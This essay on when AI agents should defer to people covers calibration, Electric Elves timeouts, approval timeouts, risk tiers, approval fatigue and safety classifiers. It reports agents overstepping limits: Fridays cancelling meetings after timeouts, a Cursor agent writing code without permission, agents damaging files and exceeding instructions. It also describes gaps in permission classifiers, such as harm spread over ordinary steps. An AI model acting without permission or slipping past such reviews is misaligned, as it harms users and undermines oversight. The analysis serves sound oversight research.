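All these rules assume calibrated probabilities. A calibrated agent is right in 90 per cent of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 0.9. Suppose the coding agent estimates that a release is 95 per cent likely to be safe, but only 80 per cent of such releases are. It publishes, with a true expected utility of 0.8, when asking would have given 0.87. If an unsafe release is worth −1 rather than 0, publishing has an expected utility of only 0.6, and overconfidence lowers expected utility by 0.27 for each such release.

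Saketos and colleagues had two models answer each question 20 times and used the proportion of matching answers as the confidence score. On medical exam questions, the score was almost useless. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79 per cent of the time and the smaller one 68 per cent. A policy that treated the score as a true probability had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best policy that learned from the expert's reviews. On mathematics problems, where the score followed accuracy more closely, treating it as a probability did about as well as one of the learning policies. A company therefore can't assume that a score that works for one kind of decision will work for another.

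Comparing the agent's past estimates with what happened can help, but an agent that chooses when to defer may not see every outcome. In Saketos and colleagues' set-up, the system receives the correct answer only if it sends the question to the expert. If a few lucky answers make the model look reliable at some confidence level, the system stops deferring at that level and no longer receives the answers that would reveal the mistake.

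The algorithm avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy, which rises as reviews accumulate. With the experiment's settings, three correct answers out of three give an estimate of only about 1 per cent, while 100 out of 100 give 87 per cent. These estimates are very cautious, and a less cautious version of the algorithm had the lowest avoidable cost in every test.

The agent also needs a calibrated estimate of each expert's accuracy. Verma and colleagues show that the training loss above can produce estimates above 1. The agent calculates an expert's probability of being right by dividing that expert's share by 1 minus the sum of all the experts' shares. In the earlier example, the engineer's probability is 0.4 / (1 − 0.4 − 0.1) = 0.8. If her share were 0.6, it would be 0.6 / (1 − 0.6 − 0.1) = 2. An error in the security agent's share would also distort the engineer's estimate,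 because the denominator includes both shares. An alternative loss estimates each expert's accuracy separately and always gives a number between 0 and 1, but Verma and colleagues found that it has other drawbacks in practice.

An expert's average accuracy also isn't enough to decide which cases an agent should defer to her. Suppose the engineer is right in 88 of 90 easy cases and 5 of 10 hard ones, or 93 of 100 overall. If the agent gets 6 of the hard ones right, deferring those to her makes the results worse. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly argues that a language model giving a doctor a second opinion adds safety only if it doesn't fail on the same cases as the doctor for the same reasons.

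Her accuracy may also change when she sees the agent's suggestion. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the recommendations came with visual explanations. It also describes a 2026 trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI working alone. The company should therefore measure the engineer's accuracy under the conditions in which she will decide.

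### Experts who get tired

Most deferral methods treat a person's accuracy as constant. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from about 83 per cent in the early morning to 72 per cent in the late morning. A much smaller drop can change who should decide. In the table above, the engineer leads the security agent by only 0.01, so if her accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.91, the security agent should decide.

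Mou and colleagues make the expert's probability of being right depend on the time as well as the case. They tested this on image labelling, with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. The share of correct final answers was 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points higher than with a rule that ignored time. When they replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were similar (3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points), but with only 200 answers from each person, the smallest gain could be due to chance.

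Most of the gain came from learning how each person's session usually goes. Removing all feedback about recent mistakes reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but the system gets it only for the cases it defers. If it classifies the engineer as tired and stops deferring cases to her, it can't detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check.

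In those experiments, the expert's accuracy changed with time, regardless of who handled the cases. If handling deferred cases tires the expert, each decision about whether to defer also affects later ones. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person whose accuracy first rises as she warms up and then falls with the number of cases she has handled. The best policy may then give the machine a moderately hard case that she would be more likely to get right, so that she is fresh for a harder one.

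The method beat the alternatives on four sets of images, whatever share of the cases went to the person. But the people were simulated, and in one set their accuracy eventually fell to between 40 and 50 per cent. Real experts may tire less, recover during breaks, or make most of their additional errors on hard cases, which would change the method's advantage.

### Whether anyone knows the utilities

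The numbers in the release example are judgements. Small errors in most of them matter little, but the value of the worst outcome has a large effect and is hard to estimate. Changing it from 0 to −1 reduced the risk that the agent may accept without asking from 11.8 to 5.4 per cent, and changing it to −10 would reduce that risk to 0.9 per cent. To check whether the agent's estimates are accurate at that level, the company would need data from hundreds of past releases, which it would not have for a new product.

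The value of holding is also easy to misjudge, because an agent that stays out now can still act later, when it may have more information, such as a new test result. *Proactive Service Agents* therefore includes the chance to observe more and intervene later in the value of doing nothing. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), the model committed to an answer for one patient, but a clinician judging the case declined to choose an urgency level because the diagnosis would become clear only with time.

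*Proactive Service Agents* also keeps permission out of the utilities. The agent should first remove every option that it has no permission for and every option whose chance of severe harm exceeds a fixed limit, then compare the expected utilities of the rest. If the utilities only penalized publishing without approval, a large enough expected gain, or an overconfident estimate of one, could outweigh the penalty. Asking for permission normally remains an option, so an agent that lacks the right to publish can still ask for it when the release looks safe.

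## Passing a decision on when the first decider does not answer

The thresholds for acting and asking are based on the assumption that the engineer will answer. If she might not, for example because she is asleep, the agent also needs rules for how long to wait and what to do if no answer comes.

### The Electric Elves

Researchers at the University of Southern California ran into this problem in 2000, when their Electric Elves project gave each member of their research group a software agent called Friday. Friday could reschedule its user's meetings, offer her as a speaker, order her lunch and track her location. According to *Electric Elves* (2008), a later account of what went wrong, the researchers had meant to study coordination among software agents. They had not expected that deciding how much an agent should do by itself would become a research problem.

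The hardest decision was whether a user would get to a meeting on time. She usually knew better than Friday, but her colleagues had to wait in the meeting room while Friday waited for her answer. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a first attempt to handle such decisions, in which Friday asked users what they wanted in each situation and whether it should decide similar cases alone in future. A standard learning program turned the answers into rules. When a rule left the decision to the user, Friday waited indefinitely for her answer, which wasted her colleagues' time.

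The researchers then added a timeout, so that Friday decided if the user had not answered within five minutes. This helped, but the agents made some serious mistakes once they were running day and night. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the timeout forced it to choose. Tambe's Friday volunteered him, also after a timeout, for a talk he did not want to give. It also cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised wrongly from its training examples. Another user's Friday moved a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was applying its rule correctly, but the rule did not include the nuisance to everyone else.

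### A planned sequence of handovers

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of actions that the agent plans in advance. Some actions give the decision to a person or machine, perhaps for a limited time. Others change the team's plan to allow more time for the decision, for example by postponing a meeting. The sequence ends as soon as whoever has the decision makes it. For the software release, the coding agent might ask the engineer, wait ten minutes, postpone the release, ask again, and then decide by itself.

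To compare such sequences, the agent needs estimates of four quantities. Decision quality is the average value of a given person's or machine's decisions, allowing for how often they are wrong and how much harm the mistakes do. Response probability is the chance that somebody replies by a given time. Wait cost is the harm to the team from leaving the decision unmade until that time, and it rises faster for urgent decisions. The fourth quantity is what the team loses by changing its plan.

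Suppose the agent asks a person and takes the decision back at time T if she has not replied. Then:

Expected utility = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [Q(person) − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Q(agent) − W(T)]

Q is decision quality and W(t) is the loss from waiting until time t. The first term covers every moment the first decider might reply, weighted by p(t), the probability density of a reply at that moment. The second covers the case where she doesn't reply in time, which has probability S(T).

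### When to take the decision back

Suppose the engineer's decision about the release is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 6. Her replies arrive at a rate of 0.2 a minute, so she takes five minutes on average, and waiting t minutes costs 0.04t². The agent has waited t minutes without a reply and is considering one more short moment. Per minute of extra waiting, it gains a 0.2 chance of a decision that is better by 4, which is worth 0.8. The wait cost is meanwhile rising by 0.08t a minute, the derivative of 0.04t². The agent should take the decision back when the two are equal:

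Response rate × (Q(person) − Q(agent)) = rate at which the wait cost is rising

0.2 × 4 = 0.08T, so T = 10 minutes

If the agent acts at once, the expected utility is 6. If it waits without limit, it always gets the engineer's decision, but the average of t² is 2 / 0.2² = 50, so waiting reduces utility by an average of 0.04 × 50 = 2 and the expected utility is 8.0. If it takes the decision back after ten minutes, the engineer still answers in time in 86 per cent of cases. The average quality is then 9.46 and the average loss from waiting is 1.19, so the expected utility is 8.27.

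The timed handover is only slightly better here, but other numbers change the picture:

| | Best time to take over | Act at once | Wait without limit | Five-minute timeout | Best timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 10 min | 6 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.27 |
| Agent's decision worth only 1 | 22.5 min | 1 | 8.0 | 6.16 | 8.02 |
| Engineer replies in 20 min on average | 2.5 min | 6 | −22 | 6.04 | 6.24 |

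In the second row, the five-minute timeout does worse than no timeout because it often passes the decision to an agent that decides badly. The same thing happened with the weekly research meeting. The third row shows that a slow replier should get less time than a quick one.

The calculation assumes that the engineer is as likely to reply in the eleventh minute as in the first. Scerri and colleagues consider this a reasonable approximation for people who move around during the day, but silence is often a sign that nobody is there. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that she is asleep and will not reply tonight. After ten minutes of silence, the chance that she is awake has fallen from 70 to 24 per cent. Given this initial 30 per cent chance that she is asleep, the agent should take the decision back after about 4.7 minutes instead of 10.

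### Buying time

Postponing the release makes further waiting less harmful, though it doesn't undo the harm already done. Suppose the engineer has been silent for ten minutes, and the agent tells customers that the release will be ten minutes late. If this returns the rate of harm to its starting level, the agent can again ask, wait ten minutes and then decide, which is worth 8.27. Even if the announcement reduces that value by 1, postponing is worth 7.27, compared with 6 for deciding immediately.

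The agent makes the same comparison again ten minutes later. If every postponement carries a penalty of 1, the agent should keep postponing for as long as the engineer is silent, much like the Friday that moved one meeting almost 50 times. But customers probably mind a third delay more than the first. If the penalty is 1 for the first postponement, 2 for the second and 3 for the third, the agent should postpone twice and then decide, because a third postponement would gain only 2.27, less than its penalty. The improved Friday similarly gave each delay of a meeting a larger penalty than the one before, and ruled out a fourth.

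### Why no sequence is always best

A longer sequence isn't necessarily better. If each minute of waiting adds the same loss and the chance of a reply stays the same, the agent faces the same choice every minute. It should therefore either decide at once or leave the decision with the engineer indefinitely. In the example, each minute of waiting gains 0.8, so the agent should wait if a minute's delay loses 0.5 and decide at once if it loses 1. Taking the decision back later makes sense only if the loss per minute grows, a reply becomes less likely, or the agent's own decision improves in the meantime.

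Scerri and colleagues prove a general version of this result and two other results. The first is that postponing to allow more time for a reply is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected harm from waiting by more than the harm the postponement itself causes. In their example, postponing helps most when the chance of a reply is middling, because extra time makes little difference if the person will probably never answer or is about to answer. The second is that no fixed number of postponements is right everywhere, since for any number there is some situation in which exactly that many is best.

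They then generated random teams of 3 to 25 possible deciders and computed the best sequence for each. In 70 per cent of cases, the best sequence contained more than one handover. When wait costs rose very slowly, the agent usually did best to give the decision to the best decider and leave it there. When they rose fast, it did best to give that decider a brief chance to answer and then act itself. Longer sequences were best at rates in between, though most had fewer than eight steps. The teams were artificial, and their wait costs all rose exponentially, which favours eventually taking the decision back.

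### How Friday chose its plan

Friday found its sequence with a Markov decision process, the method that ACAS Xa uses to choose its advisories. Each state in the process recorded facts such as the time, the user's location, whether she had replied and how often the meeting had moved. In each state, Friday could ask her, wait, delay the meeting, cancel it, or announce whether she would attend. The value of an action is its immediate gain or loss plus the average value of the states that might follow. The program recalculated these values until they stopped changing, then picked the best action for each of the roughly 2,800 states that every meeting had.

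The state includes the user's location, so Friday could change its plan when she left her office. The researchers assumed that she would take five minutes on average to answer at her workstation, but an hour on a handheld device. In their simplified model, for a small meeting with the user in her office, Friday's own decision was worth 14.8, and asking her first and then deciding was worth 41.9. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, both options were worth 14.6.

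Some decisions could be made more simply. The Fridays also held auctions to choose speakers for the group's research meetings, and the program had to decide when to stop waiting for bids. Because the penalties and the pattern of bids hardly varied, the researchers could replace the decision process with three lines of code that waited for a while and then chose. In a replay of three past auctions, the two versions closed the bidding within hours of each other.

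The researchers also varied the cost of replanning, in this case moving a meeting, and counted the states in which Friday would ask its user. The count was highest at moderate costs. When the cost is low, a mistaken delay does little harm, so Friday can decide alone. When the cost is high, Friday can confidently leave the meeting where it is. In between, the right decision depends on whether the user will turn up, which she knows better than Friday does. An agent may therefore act least autonomously when the stakes are moderate. However, the count gives every state equal weight, so it doesn't show how often Friday would ask users questions in practice.

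### Seven months of use

Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes by itself. The researchers report that after they introduced the decision process, no Friday repeated any of the earlier catastrophic mistakes. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a user a few minutes too early.

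This is better evidence than a simulation, because the decisions affected real people. But Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe were themselves among the users, and no comparison group used a different system at the same time. The new version also differed from the old one in more than its handovers. Scerri and colleagues explain that Friday stopped cancelling important meetings because the program now assigned a large penalty to a wrong cancellation. A single handover that took account of this penalty might have prevented some of the same mistakes. Some people also adapted to the agents by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday decided that they were late and moved the meeting.

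### Decisions due in seconds

A moving vehicle often cannot wait a few minutes for a decision, as a meeting can. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) applies the method to a large number of unmanned aircraft and a small number of people. A piece of software carries each important coordination decision around the group, looking for a person who can make it, and decides by itself if the planned sequence ends without a decision. The aircraft can therefore use human judgement without depending on a prompt reply.

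The machine may also be too slow to answer. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) timed language models that direct a humanoid robot. One safety condition allowed half a second for a check. Three models running on remote servers typically took about four to six seconds per command. A small model on a local computer took 1.26 seconds at its fastest setting, still more than twice the limit. Giving such a model the first chance to stop the robot would leave no time for a second decider. The paper therefore leaves urgent stops to simple on-board monitors and gives the language model only decisions that can wait for a turn of conversation.

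In continuous control, a person may take control without waiting for the machine to offer it. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) calculates how much better human control would have to be to justify a switch. This threshold is higher when the operator is inattentive and therefore less likely to step in, so the machine's planning should allow for keeping control longer when she is distracted.

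### Coding agents that pause for approval

Current advice on building agents covers when to ask a person better than what to do if the person doesn't answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the agent consult a person if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a limit. On a long task, the agent may pause, notify the user and resume when she approves. If she never does, the agent waits forever, as the first Friday agents did.

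Waiting for an answer may do little harm in much of the work agents do today. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 66 per cent of deployed agents in its survey were allowed minutes or longer to respond, and another 17 per cent had no set limit. But these figures cover how long people will wait for agents, and an agent waiting for a person may also be holding up other agents.

Several companies have gone back to the fixed timeout. Cognition's coding agent Devin by default waits 30 seconds for comments on its plan and then proceeds, unless the user has told it to wait for her approval. An engineer who takes five minutes on average to reply would answer in time about one time in ten. According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, its coding agent Jules also approves its own plan after a while if the user has moved to another page. Such timers suit a plan that the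 user can easily discard later, but the agent then takes silence as consent when she may not have seen the question. In *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that the agent had started writing code without permission after its questions expired. The reply on the company's forum called this a known issue and advised answering before the timeout.

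Another approach is to improve the decision made when the person does not answer. In January 2026, Google added a second agent to Jules that criticises every plan no person will review. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5 per cent reduction in the rate of failed tasks. In the formula, a better fallback narrows the gap between the person's decision and the machine's, so the agent should wait less.

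Systems can also ask the machine first, which reverses the order that Friday usually followed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's Codex in which a separate agent, instead of the user, approves or denies actions that would reach outside the coding agent's restricted workspace. LangChain's *approval modes* let routine actions run, have a model review the others, and return control to the user after repeated refusals or failures. Asking the machine first makes sense if it answers immediately and can recognise most of the cases that it can't handle.

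These designs raise the question of whether the person's decision is better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which human reviewers caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands and the automatic mode caught 89 per cent. If an engineer approves commands that carelessly, waiting for her delays the work without improving the decision. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not protecting their own code. The percentages also do not show how many harmless commands each side blocked. And a person who is poor at spotting dangerous commands may still be worth asking if she knows something about a command's purpose.

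### Choosing a safe default

A default decision takes effect if nobody answers. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a design for systems of many agents in which each request for human approval has a deadline. If the deadline passes, the system follows a safe default set by the organisation's policy. This prevents an agent from making the choice under time pressure, but someone still has to work out which option is safe.

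Doing nothing is often the natural default. When LookOut got no reply to its offer of help, it withdrew, and the user could still open her calendar herself. For the release, doing nothing means leaving the old version in place. But if attackers are already exploiting a flaw in that version, the damage continues. A better default might be to switch off the affected feature, which limits the harm, and the engineer can switch it back on in the morning. The default also has to be something the agent is already allowed to do, because a missed deadline doesn't give it any new rights.

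Reversibility matters because it lets a person who answers late still apply their better judgement. Scerri and colleagues suggested, as an extension, that an agent could make a reversible decision itself and let the user undo it. Before an irreversible action, the system also has to actually pause. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that some agent frameworks could still send an e-mail or payment while waiting for approval.

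An agent can keep looking for the answer while it waits for a person to reply. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. The model makes separate deductions for notifying the person, for her answering and for the wait, because withdrawing the question spares her the work of answering but not the interruption. Suppose the coding agent can find an answer as good as the engineer's at a rate of 0.1 a minute. Good answers then arrive at a combined rate of 0.3 a minute, so the agent should continue for up to 15 minutes before falling back on its own weaker judgement. The expected utility rises from 8.27 to 9.12, before the deduction for the notification.

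### Letting users forbid an action

Users of Electric Elves sometimes knew things that the researchers' estimates missed. A user might be certain that she always answers from her office, but few people could have expressed that as a response probability. The researchers therefore let users require an action or rule out particular actions or situations. Some users barred their Fridays from moving a meeting to lunchtime, and a user could forbid any autonomous action in the last five minutes before a meeting.

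The program obeys prohibitions first, then requirements, and only then maximises expected utility, so no delay, however harmful, can justify a forbidden action. It also forbids actions that might leave the agent with no way to avoid breaking a rule. Suppose the coding agent has to take the website down before it can publish, and the engineer forbids it to publish without her or to leave the site down overnight. If she didn't answer while the site was down, the agent would have to break one of these rules. The program would therefore forbid it to take the site down unless she was certain to reply.

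Such rules are easy to state, but they rarely settle every choice. In one version of the meeting problem, the ten different rules collected from all the users eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 states, but Friday still had a great many possible plans. No individual user was willing or able to supply all ten rules. Too many prohibitions can also bring back the original problem. If the engineer forbids every action the agent could take alone, it can only wait for her, so she should leave it at least one harmless way to respond to silence.

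*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes applying the same kind of limits to the tools, resources and tasks of current agents. It adds that an agent that earns more autonomy must still respect the limits its user has chosen. For example, a coding agent with a year of good releases may have high decision quality, and the engineer may decide to lift her ban on publishing without approval, but the agent's record does not justify ignoring the ban before she lifts it.

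### Several agents waiting for one person

Scerri and colleagues planned for one decision at a time, but they recognised that a user who is handed many decisions is less likely to reply promptly to any of them. Suppose ten agents put questions to the engineer at once, so that her rate of 0.2 replies a minute is split evenly between them. Each agent can then expect only 0.02 replies a minute and, with the earlier values, should take its decision back after one minute. By then, there is a 2 per cent chance that she has answered any given question. Although each agent has calculated its timeout correctly, together they have interrupted her ten times and will make almost all the decisions without her.

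## Weighing which decisions deserve a person's attention

When ten agents ask the engineer questions at once, somebody has to decide which questions reach her and in what order she answers them. Both choices depend on how much each decision matters and how much she can improve it.

### What makes a decision important

The importance of a decision has four main components. The stakes are what each affected person could lose. The others are the number of people affected, how much of a mistake somebody could later undo, and urgency. The first three combine by multiplication:

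Lasting loss from a mistake = loss per person × number of people × share that nobody can undo

Suppose the documentation agent publishes a wrong instruction that would waste €2 worth of time for each of 10,000 customers, or €20,000 in total. If a correction would prevent 90 per cent of that loss, the lasting loss is €2,000. If the coding agent deletes one customer's only copy of records worth €5,000, the full €5,000 is lost. The deletion matters more, although it affects only one customer.

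A checklist that added points for each component could overrate harmless decisions. For example, deleting an empty temporary file is irreversible and would score full points for that, even though nobody loses anything. Multiplying the components instead gives a loss of zero. Urgency is not part of the product because it affects when the person should decide. It is covered below as the loss caused by delay.

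Plain categories are easier to apply. Yan (2026) used four in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. But categories like these do not distinguish a €2 purchase from a €20,000 one.

A person also can't always judge the stakes of a command from its wording. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears out old files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history.

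### What the person adds

The engineer's attention should go where it improves the outcome most:

Gain from her attention = value of success × (her chance of success − the agent's chance)

Suppose a person has time for only one of two decisions. Success on the first is worth 1,000, and her attention would raise the chance of success from 0.98 to 0.99, for an expected gain of 10. Success on the second is worth only 200, but her attention would raise the chance from 0.6 to 0.9, for an expected gain of 60, so she should take the second.

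Handling time can reverse that choice. If the first decision takes her one minute and the second takes 30, she gains 10 a minute from the first and 2 a minute from the second. When she has more such decisions than she can handle in a day, she should favour those with the highest gain per minute.

The company would need records of more than a thousand comparable decisions by the agent, and as many by the engineer, to reliably tell an accuracy of 0.98 from 0.99. That difference is worth 1,000 on a decision worth 100,000, so uncertainty about accuracy matters most where the stakes are highest. A company without such records may reasonably reserve its most serious decisions for the engineer as a precaution.

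### Risk tiers

Nobody can estimate these quantities for every action, so designers often sort decisions into a few tiers. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, propose three:

| Tier | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Data entry, basic customer support | The AI |
| Moderate | Shopping suggestions, content moderation | The AI proposes, and a person supervises |
| Grave | Surgical robots, autonomous weapons | A person, with the AI in support |

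*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, suggests a similar scheme but adds actions that the agent may never take. Tiers can also differ in the kind of attention they require. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's service for building agents lets a person either confirm a proposed action or take back control to change its details.

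Tiers based on stakes can conflict with the gain calculation. They would send the engineer the decision worth 1,000 and leave the agent the one worth 200, even though she would have helped more with the second. Liu and Xu have another reason for giving people the high-stakes decisions, which is that somebody must be able to answer for the result. That reason holds only if the engineer can judge the case. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* points out that escalation fails when the person lacks the context, time or expertise.

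The boundaries between tiers also cause mistakes. The automatic mode of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets the agent read files and edit the project's own files without review. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, checks most other actions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that more than a third of the actions that changed anything fell into the unreviewed tier. Some of these were edits to files that recorded the state of running services. Such an edit can do as much harm as a command, so the exemption is not always safe, even though developers can normally restore an earlier version of a file. The designers had sorted actions by the tool the agent used, which is only a rough guide to the consequences.

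### Small actions that add up

A tier based on individual actions can leave a large total unreviewed. If the coding agent may spend up to €50 per purchase without asking, it could make 40 purchases of €45 in a day and spend €1,800. A daily limit of €200 would stop it at the fifth purchase, which would bring the total to €225. The company can also keep a running total of expected harm, so that 200 slightly risky corrections eventually prompt a review.

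Running totals work only when the combined harm equals the sum of the separate harms. The agent might be allowed to read the customer list and to send e-mail outside the company, with little risk from either action alone. If it e-mails the list outside the company, it leaks the data. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. The reviewer therefore needs to know what the agent has already done and where the data is going.

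Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a partial remedy. The classifier treats a chain of joined commands as one action, and when the agent runs a program it wrote earlier, the classifier evaluates the program's contents. A harmful change spread over many separate, ordinary-looking steps is harder to recognise, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own approval system.

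### Which request to answer first

Some requests will still need the engineer. If each costs a constant amount for every minute it remains unsettled, and she handles one at a time, she should serve first the request with the highest value of:

Cost of delay per minute / minutes of handling time

Suppose three requests are waiting.

| Request | Cost of delay per minute | Handling time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
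| A | 2 | 10 minutes | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 2 minutes | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 5 minutes | 0.6 |

The total cost depends on when she finishes each one:

| Rule | Order | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ratio first | C, B, A | 3×5 + 1×7 + 2×17 | 56 |
| Shortest first | B, C, A | 1×2 + 3×7 + 2×17 | 57 |
| Highest cost of delay first | C, A, B | 3×5 + 2×15 + 1×17 | 62 |
| Order of arrival | A, B, C | 2×10 + 1×12 + 3×17 | 83 |

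The ratio works because swapping any two neighbours in the queue that are in the wrong order lowers the total. If A goes just before C, C waits another 10 minutes at 3 a minute, which adds 30 to the total. If C goes just before A, A waits another 5 minutes at 2 a minute, which adds 10. No other order therefore has a lower total than the one that follows the ratios.

This is Smith's rule, from 1956. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* notes that it is optimal when the questions are of equal length, only the person can answer them, and the agents have no other work. Once agents can search for answers or carry on with other parts of their tasks, no ranking that scores each agent separately is always optimal.

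For example, suppose the agent that sent C has 12 minutes of other work to do before it can finish, with or without an answer. The order C, B, A now has a penalty of 77, because C's task cannot end before minute 12. The order B, C, A has a penalty of 72. Waiting two minutes for B does not delay C's task, but waiting ten minutes for A would. Whether C can wait therefore depends on what else is in the queue.

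The paper's own method calculates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other because they share the same person. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07 per cent of the best possible, and 18 to 31 per cent lower than under three common rules for when to ask the person. The method requires known probabilities and costs, which a company would have to estimate.

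Smith's rule also assumes that costs rise steadily. If a fault will cost far more once customers start work at nine o'clock, then at half past eight the engineer may need to fix it before handling a request with a higher ratio.

### One person and many robots

Robotics researchers have studied how many machines one person can supervise. *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) describes two standard measures. Neglect tolerance is how long a robot works after a command before its performance drops noticeably, and interaction effort is the time the person needs to deal with it. A simple estimate of the number of robots she can handle, called the fan-out, is:

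Fan-out = time a robot works alone / time it needs from the person

A robot that works alone for 16 minutes and then needs two minutes of help has a fan-out of 8. This estimate comes from Olsen and Wood, whose experiments used simulated robots in a search task. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), they found diminishing returns beyond about eight robots and expected the number to depend heavily on the task. The 2014 paper's own experiments suggested that some tasks have no such plateau.

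*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the load on an operator by multiplying the number of robots by the share of time each needs her. In one task with a test tube, a robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of work. Ten such robots would occupy her for 31 per cent of the time, compared with 8.5 per cent for ten robots doing the easiest of the four tasks. The experimenters measured one robot at a time, so they did not test whether one operator could manage ten.

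An average load says little about waiting. If the ten test-tube robots needed help at random moments, about a quarter of their requests would arrive while another robot already needed her. Waiting grows much faster than the load. For requests that arrive at random and vary widely in length, a standard result from queueing theory is:

Average wait = average handling time × load / (1 − load)

If a person takes five minutes on average to handle a request, the average wait is five minutes when she is busy half the time and 45 minutes when she is busy 90 per cent of the time. If a company gives her as many agents as the fan-out allows, she has no spare time and the queue can grow without limit.

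Ordering requests better reduces waiting but not the operator's workload. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) therefore lets each robot decide whether to join the queue, much as a model should defer fewer questions when its expert is busy. *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* (2022) instead advises the operator on which robot to help when robots can finish alone but work faster with assistance.

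### How people handle approval requests

Many current agents ask for approval one action at a time, and users approve nearly every request. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of requests, and in August 2026 it reported 97 per cent. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. They may have read plans more closely, or they may have rejected harmless plans because they preferred a different approach.

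People appear to check requests less carefully as the requests accumulate. In an Anthropic experiment, paid testers each saw one dangerous command. They blocked about 17 per cent of these commands when they came early in a session and about 5 per cent when they came after 50 or more requests. This decline is called approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect pressure to deliver as well as fatigue, and does not necessarily mean that users trust the agent more.

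Some users stop answering approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request showed the command but not what it would do to the files. Because all of these are reports of damage, they do not show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

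Fewer requests do not necessarily produce better decisions. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

| What produced a request | Requests per person | Share of the overreaching requests that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 18 | 40.3% |
| A model's judgement | 10 | 46.1% |
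| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% |

Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" 81 per cent of the time, so their rules postponed most decisions instead of settling them. The comparison has weaknesses. People in the last group saw requests only in the categories where they had chosen "ask", and Yan recruited some of them separately after the random assignment. The session took about 11 minutes, which is little time for fatigue to develop. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group approved.

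Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated longer sessions. In one version, the reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. The share of dangerous actions that got through fell from 57 per cent when the system sent her all 125 actions to 42 per cent when it sent her only the riskiest 64 per cent. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, so the best share to send to real reviewers is unknown.

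The number of approvals is also an incomplete measure of oversight. The Singapore Consensus cites evidence from Anthropic that experienced users auto-approve actions more often but also interrupt their agents more often. These users may be watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

### What filters achieve

A filter can spare the engineer from reviewing actions that look safe by letting them through. On Anthropic's own data, the classifier in Claude Code wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

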